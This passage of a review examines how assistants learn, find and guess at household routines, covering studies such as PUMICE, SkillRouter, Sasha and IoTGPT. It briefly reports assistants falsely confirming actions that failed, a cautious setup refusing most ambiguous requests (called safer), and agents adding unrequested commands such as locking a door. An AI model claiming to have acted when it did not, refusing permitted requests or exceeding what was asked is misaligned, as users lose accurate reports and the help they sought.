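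Conditions also make it difficult to teach an agent. In a study by Li, Radensky and colleagues (2019), *Interactive Task and Concept Learning from Natural Language Instructions and GUI Demonstrations*, 58 people explained to an imaginary agent how to do a task that depended on circumstances, such as playing different music at different times of day. The researchers presented the tasks mainly in pictures so that participants would choose their own words. One group also saw a screenshot of a relevant app, with an arrow pointing to the information that mattered.

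Of the people who saw no screenshot, 33% used vague terms such as "daytime", compared with 9% of those who saw one. People who could see a clock tended to say something like "before 7 pm". Similarly, if a parent says "turn up the heating if the nursery is cold", a home assistant might get them to give a specific temperature just by showing the current one on a phone.

Many participants also left out the "else" case, which tells the agent what to do if the condition is false, although every example they had seen included one. Of 39 descriptions, 18% omitted it where the agent needed it, and another 33% omitted it where a person could have worked it out. One participant asked for an Uber if the nearest public transport was more than half a mile away, but did not say to use public transport otherwise. Participants also expected the agent to know what "weekend" and "sunset" meant, so they seem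 to have talked to it much as they would to another person.

### Asking about each gap

Li and colleagues built their findings into PUMICE, an agent for Android phones that combines explanation with demonstration. In their example, the user says, "If it's hot, order a cup of Iced Cappuccino." PUMICE's semantic parser recognises the structure of the sentence but can't interpret either half. It replaces each half with a placeholder labelled with the type of meaning it needs, which is a true-or-false value for "it's hot" and a procedure for the coffee order.

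The type of each placeholder determines what PUMICE asks the user. PUMICE asks how to tell whether it's hot, and the user answers that the temperature is above 85 degrees Fahrenheit. The parser can interpret the comparison but not "temperature", so PUMICE asks how to find that value. The user opens a weather app and points to the reading, while PUMICE highlights the items on the screen that could be temperatures. PUMICE then asks how to order the drink, and the user places an order in the Starbucks app.

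Finally, PUMICE asks what to do if it's not hot, the case that many people had left out. The user answers "Order a cup of Hot Latte". The user doesn't need to give a second demonstration, because PUMICE has already gone through the app's menu and learned ordering as a procedure in which the drink can be changed.

PUMICE saves these meanings for reuse. If the user later says "if the oven is hot, start the cook timer", it asks whether "hot" means the same as it did for the coffee. The user can say no, set a threshold of 400 degrees and show PUMICE where to find the oven's temperature. Voxelurn prevented "red" from acquiring several meanings, but PUMICE allows several for "hot". It stores the context with each meaning and checks with the user before reusing one. In a family, for example, "late" could mean eight o'clock for the baby and midnight for the parents.

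Ten people tested PUMICE on four tasks, including setting an early alarm if traffic was heavy. All ten completed every task, and each person took 19 to 25 minutes in total. The six with little or no programming experience averaged 23 minutes, and the four programmers averaged 22. Everyone had seen a worked example and could keep trying until the result was right, and the researchers did not compare PUMICE with another system. The test shows that non-programmers can teach an agent this way, but not that this method works better than others.

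One participant objected that teaching the agent could take longer than doing the task "with 5 taps". That objection is fair for an occasional coffee order but weaker for something that happens every evening. PUMICE also could not combine conditions, as in "cold and raining", and it carried out tasks immediately instead of waiting for a condition to come true. Both limits would matter at home.

### What language-model agents have adopted

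Users can now teach a commercial agent by demonstrating a task and explaining it at the same time. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced this feature in July 2026, according to Android Authority's *Forget prompts* (2026). The user records a task on a Mac while talking through it, and Claude turns the recording into a proposed skill, which the user can read before saving. A skill is a saved procedure that an agent finds by its name and short description and opens when needed. Anthropic's *How to create custom skills* recommends speaking during the recording because this gives Claude "context it can't get from your screen alone", such as why the user skips a step. PUMICE's developers had combined speech with demonstration for the same reason.

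Users can also teach Claude entirely by conversation. In Anthropic's *How to create a skill with Claude through conversation*, the user describes a process and Claude asks for details, including when the user would need the skill and "What makes output good for this type of work?" That last question concerns the purpose of the task as well as its steps, which goes beyond anything in PUMICE's dialogue. For Claude's browser extension, Anthropic suggests refining an instruction until it works reliably and then saving it as a shortcut, much as Voxelurn's users could run a series of commands before naming it.

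These guides explain how the features work but give no results. Small studies of similar systems do. *ALLOY* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent that records what a person does in a web browser and turns it into a diagram of subtasks, which the person can edit. Twelve participants each did one task by demonstration, one by writing a prompt and one by assembling the diagram by hand. The first attempt was satisfactory for 9 of the 12 demonstrations, 7 of the 12 prompts and 10 of the 12 hand-built diagrams. The paper concludes that demonstration captured users' intentions better than both alternatives, but these counts don't show that it did better than building the diagram by hand.

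ALLOY did much better on reuse. All 12 participants adapted their demonstrated workflow to a related task with a written instruction, in no more than two attempts. In the paper's example, a user who has demonstrated how to research an iPhone asks for a Huawei phone instead. Helpa could do this only when the words of the command matched the recording exactly, so language models have clearly improved reuse. But they have not solved the problem of missing reasons. ALLOY acknowledges that it mainly captures how people act and leaves out much of why, and it does not yet support conditions or loops.

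Adding speech to a demonstration helps, but the explanations still have gaps. In *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025), 20 people taught a system by showing and talking, and the system then presented what it had learned in the same form. Nineteen found the teaching easy. Most had time to correct the system only once, yet its programs became 16.68% more complete on average. Parts of the activity were therefore missing from the programs after the first lesson, and people could supply some of them once they saw what the system had learned.

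Other recent systems also use a single demonstration, but in different ways. *Instruction Agent* (2025) follows the recorded steps strictly, to do the task the user's way where a model might otherwise use a more common method. *AppAgent-Claw* (2026) adds annotation and validation before it reuses a recording. In *UI-Mate* (2026), users can correct the model's description of their steps and save the workflow in a personal library. They then explicitly attach the workflow to a task, so the agent never has to recognise a name.

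In *SkillComposer*, Woods and Seifi (2026) removed the teaching step. Their system for programming simulated robots finds sequences that recur in a user's successful programs and turns them into skills, which a language model names. In a test, 12 beginners needed an average of 1.9 prompts to rearrange objects, compared with 5.8 using a plain language model. But the system also had a second model that checked each program before it ran, and in separate tests, most of the improvement in success came from that check. On tasks with several steps, the success rate was 32% with or without learned skills, and 100% with the checker alone.

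The resulting names, such as "hand_object_to_user", describe actions and are not names a parent would use for a bedtime routine. The method could find four actions that regularly occur together, but someone would still have to connect them with "baby's down".

Anthropic's two guides don't reserve any phrases, so they have no equivalent of Voxelurn's protected core. A language model understands ordinary English from the start, so users no longer have to learn a core language, but there is also no small set of exact commands to protect. Voxelurn's users also chose between possible readings of each line. No one has to do that for a skill, so a line such as "make it quiet downstairs" could mean muting the speaker one evening and stopping the dishwasher another.

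### What a definition settles and what it leaves open

In Voxelurn, a definition could be complete because a palm tree is finished once its blocks are in place. Helpa's task was also finished when the flight page loaded. "Baby's down" stays in effect for hours after its four actions are done, so those actions don't fully define it.

Once the mother has given a good definition, the agent no longer has to guess which devices to include or how to set them. She may still define the wrong actions, a problem that a later section covers.

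The agent can only guess a routine's purpose unless the user explains it. If the family buys a soundbar, an agent told only to "mute the living-room speaker" will leave the soundbar playing. If the user has also explained that the parents want their daughter to sleep, the agent could mute the soundbar too, or at least ask whether it should.

Exceptions are harder to teach, because a definition lists what to do and the agent can't tell whether an unlisted device was left out on purpose. PUMICE's question about the "else" case would not help, because it depends on the user having said "if", and "baby's down" contains no condition. The mother could define the entire routine without either her or the agent mentioning the monitor.

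The duration is missing for a similar reason. Voxelurn's core language has a "while" command, so a formal language can easily express how long something should continue. But people have to think to say it, and for "until she wakes", the agent also needs some way to know that she has woken.

Modern skill files can record all of this because the body of a skill is ordinary text, which can include "leave the monitor on" and "keep these settings until morning". But the parents still need a reason to mention these details. PUMICE asked about "hot" because its parser had a placeholder to fill. An agent could similarly have placeholders, for every routine, for when it ends and what must keep working while it runs. Voxelurn, Helpa and PUMICE didn't have these placeholders, which would add only two questions to a lesson that the parents give once.

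The parents could probably answer the question about the end straight away. If the agent asked what must keep working, they would mention the monitor but might forget the smoke alarm. The agent would therefore need other ways to find what they left out, such as learning from the changes they make later.

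## Why do assistants run the wrong routine, or none, when the name is on record?

A definition helps only if the assistant finds it when someone says the name. Older assistants compare the spoken words with a list of saved phrases. Assistants built on language models give the model a list of names and descriptions, and the model decides whether one fits. Either design can miss a correctly saved routine, and several products now combine the two.

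### Matching a saved phrase

According to Google's help page, a user gives a Google Home routine a spoken trigger by choosing the starter "When I say to my assistant" and entering a phrase. When the mother later says "baby's down", software turns the sound into text, the assistant compares the text with the saved phrases, and a match starts the routine. If nothing matches, the assistant passes the words to another function, such as web search. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, calls these older assistants "template matchers" in The Verge's *How AI broke the smart home in 2025* (2025). They look for a keyword and then for a few particular words after it, such as a station after "play radio".

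A matcher doesn't have to understand the phrase, so a family can call a routine anything. But it can't handle variations that nobody has entered. According to Home Assistant's *Talking to Assist*, users should say names exactly as they defined them or create an alias. Home Assistant also has sentence triggers, which start an automation when a sentence matches a template. Users can mark words in the template as optional, so one trigger could accept both "baby's down" and "the baby's down". "She's down" would still need its own entry, and so might "babies down", if the speech recogniser writes it that way.

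A Google Nest user, LFS (2022), reported that Google Assistant had stopped recognising some of their routine names. When given the command "movie light", it searched the web and recommended businesses, with their addresses. The name had worked before, so it probably wasn't a bad choice, but somebody shopping for film equipment could use the same words. Google's support agent suggested deleting and recreating the routine. LFS never replied, so the thread doesn't show whether that helped.

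### Choosing from a list of tools

In the newer design, the model chooses among tool calls. According to its developer documentation, Home Assistant sends the model the user's words along with the name, description and parameters of each available tool. The model can call a tool or answer in words, and after a call it also writes the reply that the user hears.

The model therefore never receives the steps of a saved script. If the parents have scripts called "baby's down" and "bedtime", the model has no way to determine that only the first locks the front door unless a description mentions it. The developer documentation lists the description as optional but recommended. In its guide to scripts, Home Assistant calls writing the description the most important step and suggests writing it as "instructions to a capable assistant who has no other context". The description should cover what the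 script does, when to run it and what to tell the user afterwards.

A description such as "Run this when anyone says that our daughter is asleep or down for the night" would probably cover "she's down", which an exact match would miss. But the model can also make mistakes that a matcher can't. It may reply to "baby's down" as conversation, run the "bedtime" script instead, or ignore both scripts and operate the devices one by one.

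Riedl gives two more reasons for failure. Language models have some randomness, so the same words may produce a different response the next day. They also have to write a call to the device's software with exactly the right syntax, and each part of the call could contain a mistake. The second reason applies less to a saved routine, which takes only one call.

### What the model misses when it can't see the steps

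Agents choose skills from the same kind of list, without seeing each skill's body, which contains the procedure. *SkillRouter* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much useful information this hides. The researchers took 75 tasks for which experts had identified the right skills, mixed those skills into a pool of about 80,000, and checked how often a search system ranked a right skill first.

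Three existing systems found the right skill for 56% to 68% of the tasks when they could search the skills' full text. With only names and descriptions, they found it for 19% to 25%, a drop of 37 to 44 percentage points. Public skills overlap heavily, which makes short descriptions hard to tell apart. In one example, the right skill transcribes recordings on the user's own computer and adds timestamps, while another, called "audio-transcriber", sends them to a cloud service.

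Better descriptions recovered part of the loss. A language model wrote new ones from the bodies of the right skills, without seeing the tasks. Accuracy rose from 24–27% to 53–61% for three systems, one of them the researchers' own. Searching the full text was still 7 to 21 points better. Only the right skills got new descriptions, so the gain might be smaller if every author in a library improved their descriptions.

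These results depend on what the user's request contains. The requests in the test describe a task, and the body of the right skill describes how to do it, so the two share vocabulary. The name "She's down" has almost nothing in common with its routine's steps, "mute the speaker, dim the hall light, lock the front door, set the heating to 20°C". An agent that read all four steps would still not learn that the routine is for when a child has fallen asleep. The steps would help much more with a request like "lock up and make it quiet downstairs". For a personal name, the most useful thing to add to the list is when the family says it, and the body may not contain that either.

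### Skills that agents leave unopened

An agent that can recognise the right skill may still not look for it while doing other work. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lost in Implicit Routing*, tested this on 82 computer tasks, each with files, an automatic check and the skills it requires. They kept these fixed and added irrelevant skills from a public market. In one condition, three language models did the tasks and opened skills whenever they judged them relevant. In the other, the same models saw the same tasks and skill lists but only had to choose skills.

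With 1,000 irrelevant skills in the library, the share of relevant skills that the working agents opened fell from 73.6% to 27.4%. The share of runs in which they opened no skill at all rose from 9.3% to 51.6%. Models that only had to choose still picked 73.9% of the relevant skills from the same library. The smaller libraries are closer to the number of routines in a home:

| Irrelevant skills added | Relevant skills opened during the task | Runs that opened no skill | Relevant skills picked when only choosing |
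|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.5% | 9.2% | 98.4% |
| 10 | 67.8% | 13.0% | 91.5% |
| 100 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 88.7% |
| 1,000 | 27.6% | 50.8% | 73.9% |

The two middle columns come from a slightly broader set of 86 tasks, so they differ a little from the figures above. The first row shows that part of the problem exists even when the library contains only relevant skills. The models picked almost all of these skills when choosing was their only job, but opened fewer than three quarters of them while working. The agent may not have needed some of the unopened skills.

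To find out why larger libraries made things worse, Liu and colleagues took ten of the tasks and replaced the names, descriptions and file locations of irrelevant skills with placeholders of about the same length. The models then opened 63.9% of the relevant skills, up from 18.6%, so a long list does little harm by itself. Hiding only the irrelevant descriptions worked about as well (63.3%), though that figure comes from a single run per task and model. The researchers suggest that each description acts as a small conditional instruction, "load this if that comes up", which competes with the task for the model's attention.

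Reminding the agent to consider its skills first raised the figure only to 44.6%. In one run, the model GLM-5 wrote that it would load three skills, opened one of them and failed the task. Choosing the skills in a separate step and showing the working agent only those helped more. With 100 irrelevant skills present, the agent opened 73.0% of the relevant skills, up from 53.3%, and its task success rate rose from 49.4% to 54.9%. But the extra step takes time, and even with ten irrelevant skills the median wait was 8 seconds, which is long for someone standing in a dark hall.

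In most of this study's failures, the agent opened no skill at all. Agents opened a skill outside the relevant set in only 2.32% of runs. But the researchers drew the irrelevant skills at random and made sure none duplicated a relevant one, while a family's routines often resemble each other. "Baby's down", "bedtime" and "movie night" might all dim the hall light, so the risk of picking the wrong routine is probably higher at home than in this study.

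*SkillCoach* (Zhu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses libraries that are closer to this situation. For each task, the library contains the right skills, two unrelated ones, and three that sound similar but don't apply. *SkillCoach* scores the choice of skill separately from the result, because an agent can open the wrong skill and still pass the final check by trial and error. If "bedtime" runs instead of "baby's down", anyone who checks only the hall light will think the right routine ran.

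### How a home differs from a public library

None of these studies tested private names, and home use differs from them in ways that could make errors more or less likely. Homes have far fewer routines. Home Assistant warns users not to expose more than 128 scripts and tools, because the model's interface then returns an error, so the 1,000-skill result could not occur there. Running a saved routine takes one call, while Liu and colleagues' tasks took about 15 minutes each, which gave an agent plenty of time to lose track of its skills. A parent also usually says the routine's name or something close to it, whereas Zheng and colleagues trained their own system on requests written to avoid the skill's name.

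But a missed routine is harder to work around at home. When Claude Opus 4.6 worked with 1,000 irrelevant skills, the share of relevant skills it opened fell from 81.3% to 30.9%, but its success rate fell only from 64.9% to 62.2%. It could often find another way to do the task because the instructions described the result. The phrase "Baby's down" gives no such description, so an agent that fails to open the routine has no other way to learn that the hall light should be at 10% or that the front door should be locked.

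The percentages therefore don't predict how often an assistant will miss a family's routines, and stronger models have come out since. The finding most likely to carry over is the gap between recognising a routine when asked about it and using it when it's needed. An assistant that does nothing when a parent says "baby's down" may still answer correctly when asked "Which routine is for when the baby's asleep?"

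### What product reports show

People mostly complain online about their assistants when something has gone wrong, so their complaints can't show how often routines fail. But a complaint can help locate the fault if the user also tried the same routine another way.

The clearest example of an assistant failing to recognise a name is in *24 hours with Alexa Plus* (2025), by the Verge reviewer Jennifer Pattison Tuohy. She had a routine that started her coffee machine when she said "make me a coffee". After she upgraded to Alexa+, Amazon's assistant built on language models, it replied, "I'm sorry, I can't actually make coffee for you." When she asked it to run her "make me a coffee" routine, it asked which of her two coffee routines she meant and ran the one she picked. It also made a second cup when she asked for the machine directly.

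The saved routine was intact and the coffee machine was connected. Alexa+ could find the routine when the user said the word "routine", but it had taken "make me a coffee" literally, as a request to make coffee itself rather than run the routine. An assistant could similarly mistake "Baby's down" for news rather than a command.

The next morning, Alexa+ told Tuohy that it couldn't run routines on demand, although it had done so the day before, a problem that a better name would not have fixed. In December 2025, she wrote in The Verge that Alexa+ still failed to run the coffee routine reliably and gave a different explanation almost every time. By then the cause could have been the name, the model's account of its own abilities, or the software between Alexa and the coffee machine. Another Verge review, *Amazon alexa plus hardware event smart home*, describes Amazon's approach as using the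 language model to interpret a request and pass it to conventional device controls. The reviewer suspected that this fails when the model misinterprets the request or the device's software lacks the necessary function.

Schenck (2026), in *Android Auto users are frustrated that Gemini won't run their routines*, reported in July that Gemini could run people's Google Home routines from their phones, but not once they had connected the phones to Android Auto, Google's system for car displays. Some heard "something went wrong", and others got "random" responses. The names and saved routines were the same on the phone and in the car, so the fault probably lay in the connection to the car rather than in the names. Gemini may have given random responses because it had no access to the routines in the car and treated the phrase as an ordinary remark. Some users had no trouble. Google's list of known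 issues had no open entry for the problem, and Android Authority had asked the company for comment.

The false confirmations on smartwatches in September also look like a connection fault. One user's lights, air conditioning and vacuum all failed, whereas a misunderstood name would affect only one device or routine. McNeal noted that Gemini controlled the same homes without trouble from a phone or a smart speaker, and that the Google Home app seemed to work on the watches. The fault was therefore probably between Gemini on the watch and Google Home. Gemini's claim to have acted was a separate error.

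One fault reported later that month did depend on names. *Google is working to fix two more frustrating Home bugs* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that a user's Nest Mini speakers stopped controlling lights with Swedish names but still controlled those with English names. The user was still on the older Google Assistant, so Gemini did not cause the fault. Google confirmed the fault and promised a fix within 24 to 48 hours. A routine with a Swedish name needs the same recognition step, though the report covers only lights.

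Keverenge also reported on routines that were set to start when people dismissed an alarm but had stopped doing so. These routines start without a spoken name, so something else must be at fault. Removing recent updates to the Google app restored the feature for some users, and Google said it was working on a fix. Its help page lists other reasons a routine may not run, including an unsupported phone language, parental limits on device use, and a lost internet connection. Users can test a routine by pressing the play button beside its name in the Google Home app. If it runs, its stored actions work and the problem is in the voice command.

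### Checking for an exact match first

Home Assistant's *Speech-to-Phrase brings voice home* (2025) describes one fix, a setting called "prefer handling commands locally", which tries every command with the older built-in matcher before sending it to a language model. If the parents have saved "baby's down" as a sentence trigger, an exact match starts the routine without the model, so randomness, similar descriptions and a busy model cannot affect the result.

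The order of these checks is easy to get wrong. In *Sentence Conversation Trigger not matching*, a forum thread with a log from October 2025, a Home Assistant user had saved "Where are the dogs?" as a sentence trigger. The speech recogniser transcribed it correctly, but the setting that checks saved phrases before calling the model was off, so the phrase went straight to the model. With the setting on, the phrase matched more readily. Home Assistant's own pages differ on whether the setting is needed. According to one, sentence triggers work with outside models only if the setting is on. *Ollama*, a newer guide to running models on a home computer, says Home Assistant checks the triggers first and doesn't mention the setting.

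Matching first can also fail in the middle of a conversation. In *Voice Pipeline, command isn't processed locally*, Tobias found that some commands still went to the model with the setting on, although the matcher could handle them when he switched the model off. Another user explained that the matcher may miss a command that isn't the first message in a conversation, and that a conversation resets after five minutes of inactivity. According to the *Ollama* guide, sentence triggers also don't run on an answer to the model's follow-up question. If the assistant asks the father whether he needs anything else and he says "baby's down", the model has to recognise the name by itself.

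Google and Amazon have also looked for ways to restrain the model. By late 2025, according to The Verge, Google was using a more tightly constrained model to control homes, though it wanted the more powerful Gemini Live to take over eventually. *Alexa+ just quietly became way more useful* (Mehrotra, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Amazon introduced tools that let device makers connect more of their products' features to Alexa+. Those tools could let Alexa+ control more of a coffee machine's functions, but they would not teach it that "make me a coffee" is the name of a routine.

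### Aliases, descriptions and honest results

Aliases let exact matching work with the other phrases a family uses. Home Assistant's *Best practices with Assist* recommends adding whatever a person naturally calls a device, in any language. Home Assistant can also pass its aliases for devices and rooms to Google Assistant. But somebody has to think of each alias in advance, and aliases are harder to maintain in languages where names change form with grammar. Home Assistant's volunteers try to support those forms, but can't for names that users invent.

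A routine's description can cover phrases that nobody listed, such as a babysitter's, and can distinguish "baby's down" from "bedtime". Zheng and colleagues found that fuller descriptions make the right skill easier to find, but Liu and colleagues found that the descriptions of other skills draw agents away from it. With a dozen routines, a short, specific description for each is probably worth the small distraction. Google's instructions for creating a routine cover a name, starters and actions but no description, so a household using Google's routines would have to put the whole hint into the name or the phrase.

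False confirmations need a different fix, because the assistant may have understood the name correctly. Home Assistant advises users to end each script with a message about what it did or what went wrong, so that the model doesn't invent a reply or treat a missing message as a failure. The message can include a value from the script, so "baby's down" could return the lock's reported state. That is better than a fixed sentence such as "the door is locked", which the script would return even if the door were open.

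None of these measures helps with a name that nobody has saved, because it matches no phrase, alias or description. The model can still operate the lights, the lock and the heating one at a time, so it may make up a routine by guessing what the user wants.

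## What do language models get wrong when they guess at an undefined name?

A language model can turn an undefined phrase such as "make it cozy" into device settings because its training text includes a great deal about what people find cozy. The model has to infer a goal, choose devices that serve it, and pick a value for each one. If the request concerns the future, as in "make it cozy when it rains", the model must also write a lasting rule with a suitable trigger. It can make a mistake at any of these steps, or produce a sensible plan that isn't what the household wanted.

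### Guessing from a list of devices

King and colleagues studied such guesses in 2023, when few people had connected language models to smart homes. Their first prototype sent the model a single prompt with the user's command and a list of the home's rooms, devices and adjustable settings. For lasting rules, the list also included sensors. They instructed the model to refuse if no device was relevant. The model identified devices mainly by their names, so it could connect a "lamp" with reading, but it could do little with a smart plug unless the plug had a descriptive name like "humidifier plug".

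The researchers wrote 40 vague commands and tested each one in three simulated homes. The first home had only smart lights. The second also had heating and entertainment, and the third added security devices, a robot vacuum and small appliances. GPT-4 wrote one plan for each command in each home, for a total of 120. Twenty people each rated 30 plans for satisfaction and explained their ratings, so every plan had five raters.

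Some guesses were clever. In the home with only lights, the model answered "help me lower my power bill" with a rule that switched off the lights in any room without recent motion. Raters consistently scored 47% of the plans above the study's average, so that figure is not a success rate. They disagreed about another 40%. In one disputed plan, the model answered "let the guest in" by turning on the entry light. One rater was satisfied because the home had nothing more useful, and another was very unsatisfied because a light can't open a door.

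Three researchers sorted the complaints into seven patterns:

| Failure | Example request | What the model planned, or the rater's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant device, with nothing better available | "Stop cleaning after sunset" | Told the smart speaker to stop cleaning |
| Invented device | "Don't clean when people are here" | Turned off a robot the home didn't have |
| Extra device | "Give me some privacy" | Turned off the lights as well as the sound, but the rater wanted them on |
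| Missing device | "Make it less stuffy in here" | Adjusted the thermostat but ignored the diffuser |
| Unsuitable setting | "Make it cozy in here" | Lowered the speaker's volume, which could make a quiet speaker inaudible |
| Poor choice of sensor | "Don't clean when people are here" | Relied on motion in the entry, which doesn't show whether anyone is home |
| Poor trigger value | "Turn the heat off when it's hot outside" | Never defined "hot" |

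### Irrelevant devices, missing devices and unsuitable settings

Raters gave the lowest scores to plans that used an unrelated device because the home had nothing suitable, and the next lowest to plans that used a device that didn't exist. These errors were less common in better-equipped homes, where a relevant device was usually available.

Raters more often found devices missing in those homes, because they expected the model to use more of what was there. The model also tended to add devices that raters didn't want, which was their most frequent complaint when a home could support the request. American households now own an average of 21 connected devices, so a model has many chances to make both errors.

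Unsuitable settings are harder to detect because the plan may look fine to everyone except the person who asked. One user in *SMH-Bench* wants "time to sleep" to set a device called an air cube to 50% humidity, turn off its breathing light and start its fall-asleep mode. Dimming the bedroom lights would be a reasonable guess, but it would do none of these things.

Lasting rules can also be too vague. *Bridging the gap between natural user expression with complex automation programming* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that writes such rules from speech, gestures and information about the home. If a user points at a lamp and says "Turn on this light at this time every day", the gesture identifies the lamp and the clock supplies the time. The system reached 91.7% accuracy on nine types of complex rule, but Shi and colleagues list "inherent ambiguity" among its four kinds of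 error. For example, a request to "make the light warmer" doesn't specify how much warmer.

### Checking whether the home can help

King and colleagues built their improved assistant, Sasha, mainly to prevent nonsensical plans. It splits the single prompt into stages:

1. Clarifying: the model decides whether any device is relevant. If none is, Sasha tells the user and asks for more information.
2. Filtering: the model selects the smallest useful set of devices.
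3. Planning: the model chooses settings for those devices and, for a lasting rule, a trigger.
4. Execution: ordinary software sends the commands to the devices.
5. Feedback: the user can object in their own words, and the model revises the plan.

In the paper's example, a user says "I'm tired". In a home with a coffee maker, Sasha connects tiredness with coffee. In a home with only lights, it finds nothing relevant until the user adds "I need help waking up". Much also depends on the goal Sasha infers, because a tired person may want to go to bed.

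With GPT-4, the original prompt produced a plan for 16% of requests when the home had no relevant device. The separate clarifying stage cut this by 15 percentage points, while wrongful refusals rose by 4 points. Filtering raised the relevance of the chosen devices by only 0.01, from 0.63 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the remaining plans still contained many irrelevant devices. King and colleagues judged relevance by the devices IFTTT users had chosen for similar purposes, so some devices scored as irrelevant may have been good ideas.

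A cautious first stage can also refuse too much. In *AdaHome*, Lim, Li and Stein (2026) rebuilt Sasha on Llama 3.2-3B, a small model that runs on an inexpensive home computer, and turned off its feedback stage. This version gave an acceptable response to only 30% of ambiguous requests, largely because it declined so many. An assistant with that setup would probably do nothing in response to an undefined "baby's down", though that is safer than unlocking the door.

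### Seven people in a test home

King and colleagues then invited seven people to use Sasha in a laboratory fitted out as a home. The participants acted out scenes such as coming home or ending a party and gave commands in their own words, which a researcher typed. They gave 198 commands in total and needed about three per goal. They corrected the plan after 27% of commands, and Sasha rejected 6% of commands.

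Several people liked ideas from Sasha that they would not have thought of themselves. When one man said that his parents were coming to visit, Sasha set warm lighting, played jazz, turned off the TV, opened the curtains, and started the coffee machine and the cleaning robot. The man was surprised that one command had done so much.

Sasha's mistakes included missing a device. For bedtime, it turned off the living-room and entry lights but left the kitchen light on. When another participant said she was going to relax, Sasha turned off the TV she wanted to watch. When someone said that a friend had thrown up in the kitchen, Sasha sent the cleaning robot. The device was relevant, but a real robot would have spread the mess.

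Two people disagreed about whether the robot should run while they were out. Sasha kept it running when one of them left home, and she worried that something might go wrong. The other said he would expect Sasha to start the robot when he left for work, as it did. No common-sense rule could satisfy both. Each could have corrected Sasha, but it had no long-term memory, so they would have had to repeat the correction the next day.

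The study covered only immediate requests, and participants decided for themselves when a goal was complete. It shows that people can reach a result they accept within a few turns, but not how often the first guess matched what they had in mind.

### Looking up the devices and the user

*SAGE* (Rivkin, Hogan and colleagues, 2023) gives the model tools for finding missing information. One retrieves documentation for the devices in a plan, because models often failed to produce the exact names that Samsung's SmartThings platform uses for device functions. Another answers questions about the user from past commands and a profile. The system builds this profile by summarising each day's interactions and combining the summaries. A third tool lets the model ask the user directly.

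In one demonstration, the user says "Put on the game by the dresser". SAGE finds no favourite team on record, so it asks the user. It then looks up the channel and uses photographs of the TVs to identify the one by the dresser. For lasting requests, SAGE writes a short program that checks a condition every few seconds, such as whether the TV is off, and starts the agent again when the condition becomes true.

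With GPT-4, SAGE completed about 75% of 50 test tasks, compared with about 30% for simpler systems, including a version of Sasha. Those systems had no access to the preferences or photographs, and the version of Sasha could not handle lasting requests. The result is therefore stronger evidence for the value of the extra information than for that of SAGE's way of planning.

Rivkin and colleagues examined nine GPT-4 failures and attributed six to the model misreading vague commands. They ran each task three times and analyzed only tasks that failed every time, so the nine failures came from three tasks, two of them vague. In those two, they wrote, the model lacked "the common sense expected by the test design". The model may have made a real mistake, or it may have interpreted the commands in a different but defensible way.

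### Splitting a request and reusing the parts

*Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (Yu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a later agent, IoTGPT, which chooses actions and settings separately. It handles "make the bedroom ready for sleep" in three stages.

In the Decompose stage, the model splits the request into subtasks for devices the home has, such as adjusting the air conditioner, setting the humidifier and dimming the sleep light. In the Derive stage, it turns each subtask into device commands and leaves blank any values the user didn't give, such as the air conditioner's mode and temperature. In the Refine stage, it fills in those values from the user's preferences, for example with cooling and 20°C, or uses cautious defaults if it has no evidence of those preferences. IoTGPT tests the commands in a simulated home, and the user can then review and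 change them.

IoTGPT stores the results at three levels. The top level holds the request, the middle holds its subtasks with their unfilled commands, and the bottom holds the settings for a particular context, such as sleeping. If the user later says "keep the kitchen cool", IoTGPT can reuse the air-conditioner subtask without reusing the bedroom temperature.

IoTGPT stores a user's preferences in a separate table for each context. The model reads a log of past device use and estimates the user's preferred level of temperature, humidity, brightness, noise, air quality and security. Because the table records "low temperature" rather than an air-conditioner setting, IoTGPT can also apply the preference to a fan. It can add subtasks too, such as locking the windows for someone who cares a lot about security. But preferences can conflict. If a user wants a room both cool and quiet, IoTGPT turns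 on the air conditioner, even if the user cares more about quiet.

Yu and colleagues compared IoTGPT with SAGE and a rebuilt Sasha on 97 tasks in a simulated home with 26 devices. They ran each system on GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5. A system succeeded at a task if it produced every command that human annotators had listed. IoTGPT did best, succeeding at up to 83.5% of tasks on its first attempt, while Sasha succeeded at 49.5% on GPT-4o. When IoTGPT was given reworded versions of the tasks with its earlier results in memory, its success rate rose by up to 18%.

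Between 8% and 22% of IoTGPT's first attempts contained commands that the annotators had not listed. For "If there's no one at home, save energy", it turned off the appliances and also locked the door. Locking the door doesn't save energy, though some users would appreciate it. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which are stronger models than GPT-4o, added more extra commands than it did, and IoTGPT's success rate was lower with them. Yu and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the extra commands, but their definition of success doesn't penalise those, so something else must have contributed.

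The test counted missing and extra commands but ignored whether the settings suited the user. For that, Yu and colleagues turned to people.

### What the participants rated

Fifteen people aged 24 to 32 rated the three systems, all running on GPT-4o, on eight requests such as "Make me the best sleeping environment". They first saw the results in a base home with nine devices. In a second home, a fan, a smart window and a camera replaced devices such as the air conditioner, the thermostat and the door lock. The average ratings out of 7 were:

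| Question | Home | Sasha | SAGE | IoTGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did it include all the necessary commands? | Base | 2.47 | 3.68 | 5.95 |
| | New | 1.93 | 3.90 | 5.78 |
| Did the devices suit the preferences? | Base | 2.44 | 3.52 | 6.28 |
| | New | 1.93 | 3.72 | 5.63 |
| Did the settings suit the preferences? | Base | 2.20 | 3.04 | 6.02 |
| | New | 1.93 | 3.18 | 5.57 |

IoTGPT's lead was large and statistically significant on every question in both homes. Its ratings fell slightly in the new home but stayed far above the others, which supports storing "cool" instead of an air-conditioner setting.

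But the preferences were those of an imaginary person, not the participants. GPT-4o invented 100 past interactions because collecting real logs would have taken too long. IoTGPT turned these into preference tables, which the researchers explained to the participants before the session. SAGE and Sasha received the same logs, but not the tables. The participants were judging how well each system served the imaginary person, as described by IoTGPT's own summary. The high ratings show that IoTGPT can follow a summary of someone's preferences, but they are not evidence that it recovered what any participant meant by a good sleeping environment.

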